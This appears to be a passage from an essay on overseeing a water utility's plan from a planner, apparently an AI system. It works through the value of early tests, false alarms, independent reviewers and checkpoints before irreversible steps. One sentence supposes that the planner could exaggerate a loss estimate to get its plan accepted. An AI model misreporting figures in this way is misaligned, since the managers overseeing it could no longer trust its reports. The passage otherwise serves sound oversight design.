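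These values leave out what the changes cost. Moving the test is worth up to 20.2 units, so if the reservoir trial and the July shutdown together cost 8, the managers should pay for them. Keeping the works usable is worth up to 5.8, so the managers should not pay 8 for the crew and licence unless they have some other use for the works.

An early test will probably be cruder than the real thing. For example, a small reservoir in an ordinary summer is an imperfect guide to a whole network in a drought. But the test doesn't have to be very good. If it still gives a false alarm for 10% of sound plans, it needs to catch only about 25% of flawed plans to be worth as much as an alarm that catches 50% at an exit cost of 90.

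Making both changes would give the managers two alarms, but the second would add little or nothing if it is as good as the first and independent of it. After a clean first test, the probability of a flaw is about 0.12, and a later alarm would raise it to only 0.41. At an exit cost of 90, the managers should stop only if the probability is above 0.475, so the second alarm would never change their decision. It becomes useful only if they keep the exit cost below about 64, and even at 40 it adds just 2.9 units. They would do better to spend the money on improving the first test, or on a second test that looks for a different flaw.

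Who does each job matters as much as the order of the stages. The utility's hydrologists should choose the reservoir and take the measurements, with the planner's forecast on record beforehand. The managers who commissioned the plan should present the results to board members who had no part in approving it. Those members will know less about pumps, so the hydrologists need to report to them directly.

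### When staging does not fit

Some plans have to be carried out all at once. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, all vehicles had to switch at the same time. People can still stage the preparation for such a plan. Swedish officials had years to put up covered signs and rebuild junctions, and they could have called off the change at any time before that morning. Operators can also rehearse a plan in a simulation, or in another place where failure would do less harm.

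If no rehearsal is possible, the operators decide only once whether to accept the plan. With the utility's figures, they should accept it only if the probability of a flaw is below 0.25.

Delay can also do harm. London waited three decades after the 1953 flood for its barrier, and a bad enough storm tide in any of those winters could have flooded the city. If each month of waiting costs the utility 2 units, a test worth 20.2 units justifies a delay of up to ten months. The managers can often avoid the delay by testing while other work goes on, as in the redesigned plan, where the trials run during the metering. In an emergency, they could begin every step that they can cheaply reverse and hold back only the others.

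Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If the old network is failing and refusing the plan would lead to a loss of 30 units, the managers should accept an indivisible plan with a flaw probability of up to 0.325 instead of 0.25. They should get the loss estimate from someone other than the planner, which could exaggerate it to get its plan accepted.

If the probability of a flaw is between 0.25 and about 0.36, the managers would accept the plan only because of the alarm at the first checkpoint. They should refuse if they have no evidence that the alarm can catch the flaws they fear, or if, before the first stage, they can't name a result that would make them stop. They should also refuse a plan if the towns could not survive its worst outcome and no test before the irreversible step could reveal that outcome.

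A utility that refuses the plan as a whole can still carry out parts of it. It can fit the meters and move the pump scheduling one district at a time, since both are worth doing on their own and its engineers can judge the results. It gives up whatever the planner expected to save by closing the works and running the reservoirs lower, but the towns keep a drought reserve that the managers understand.
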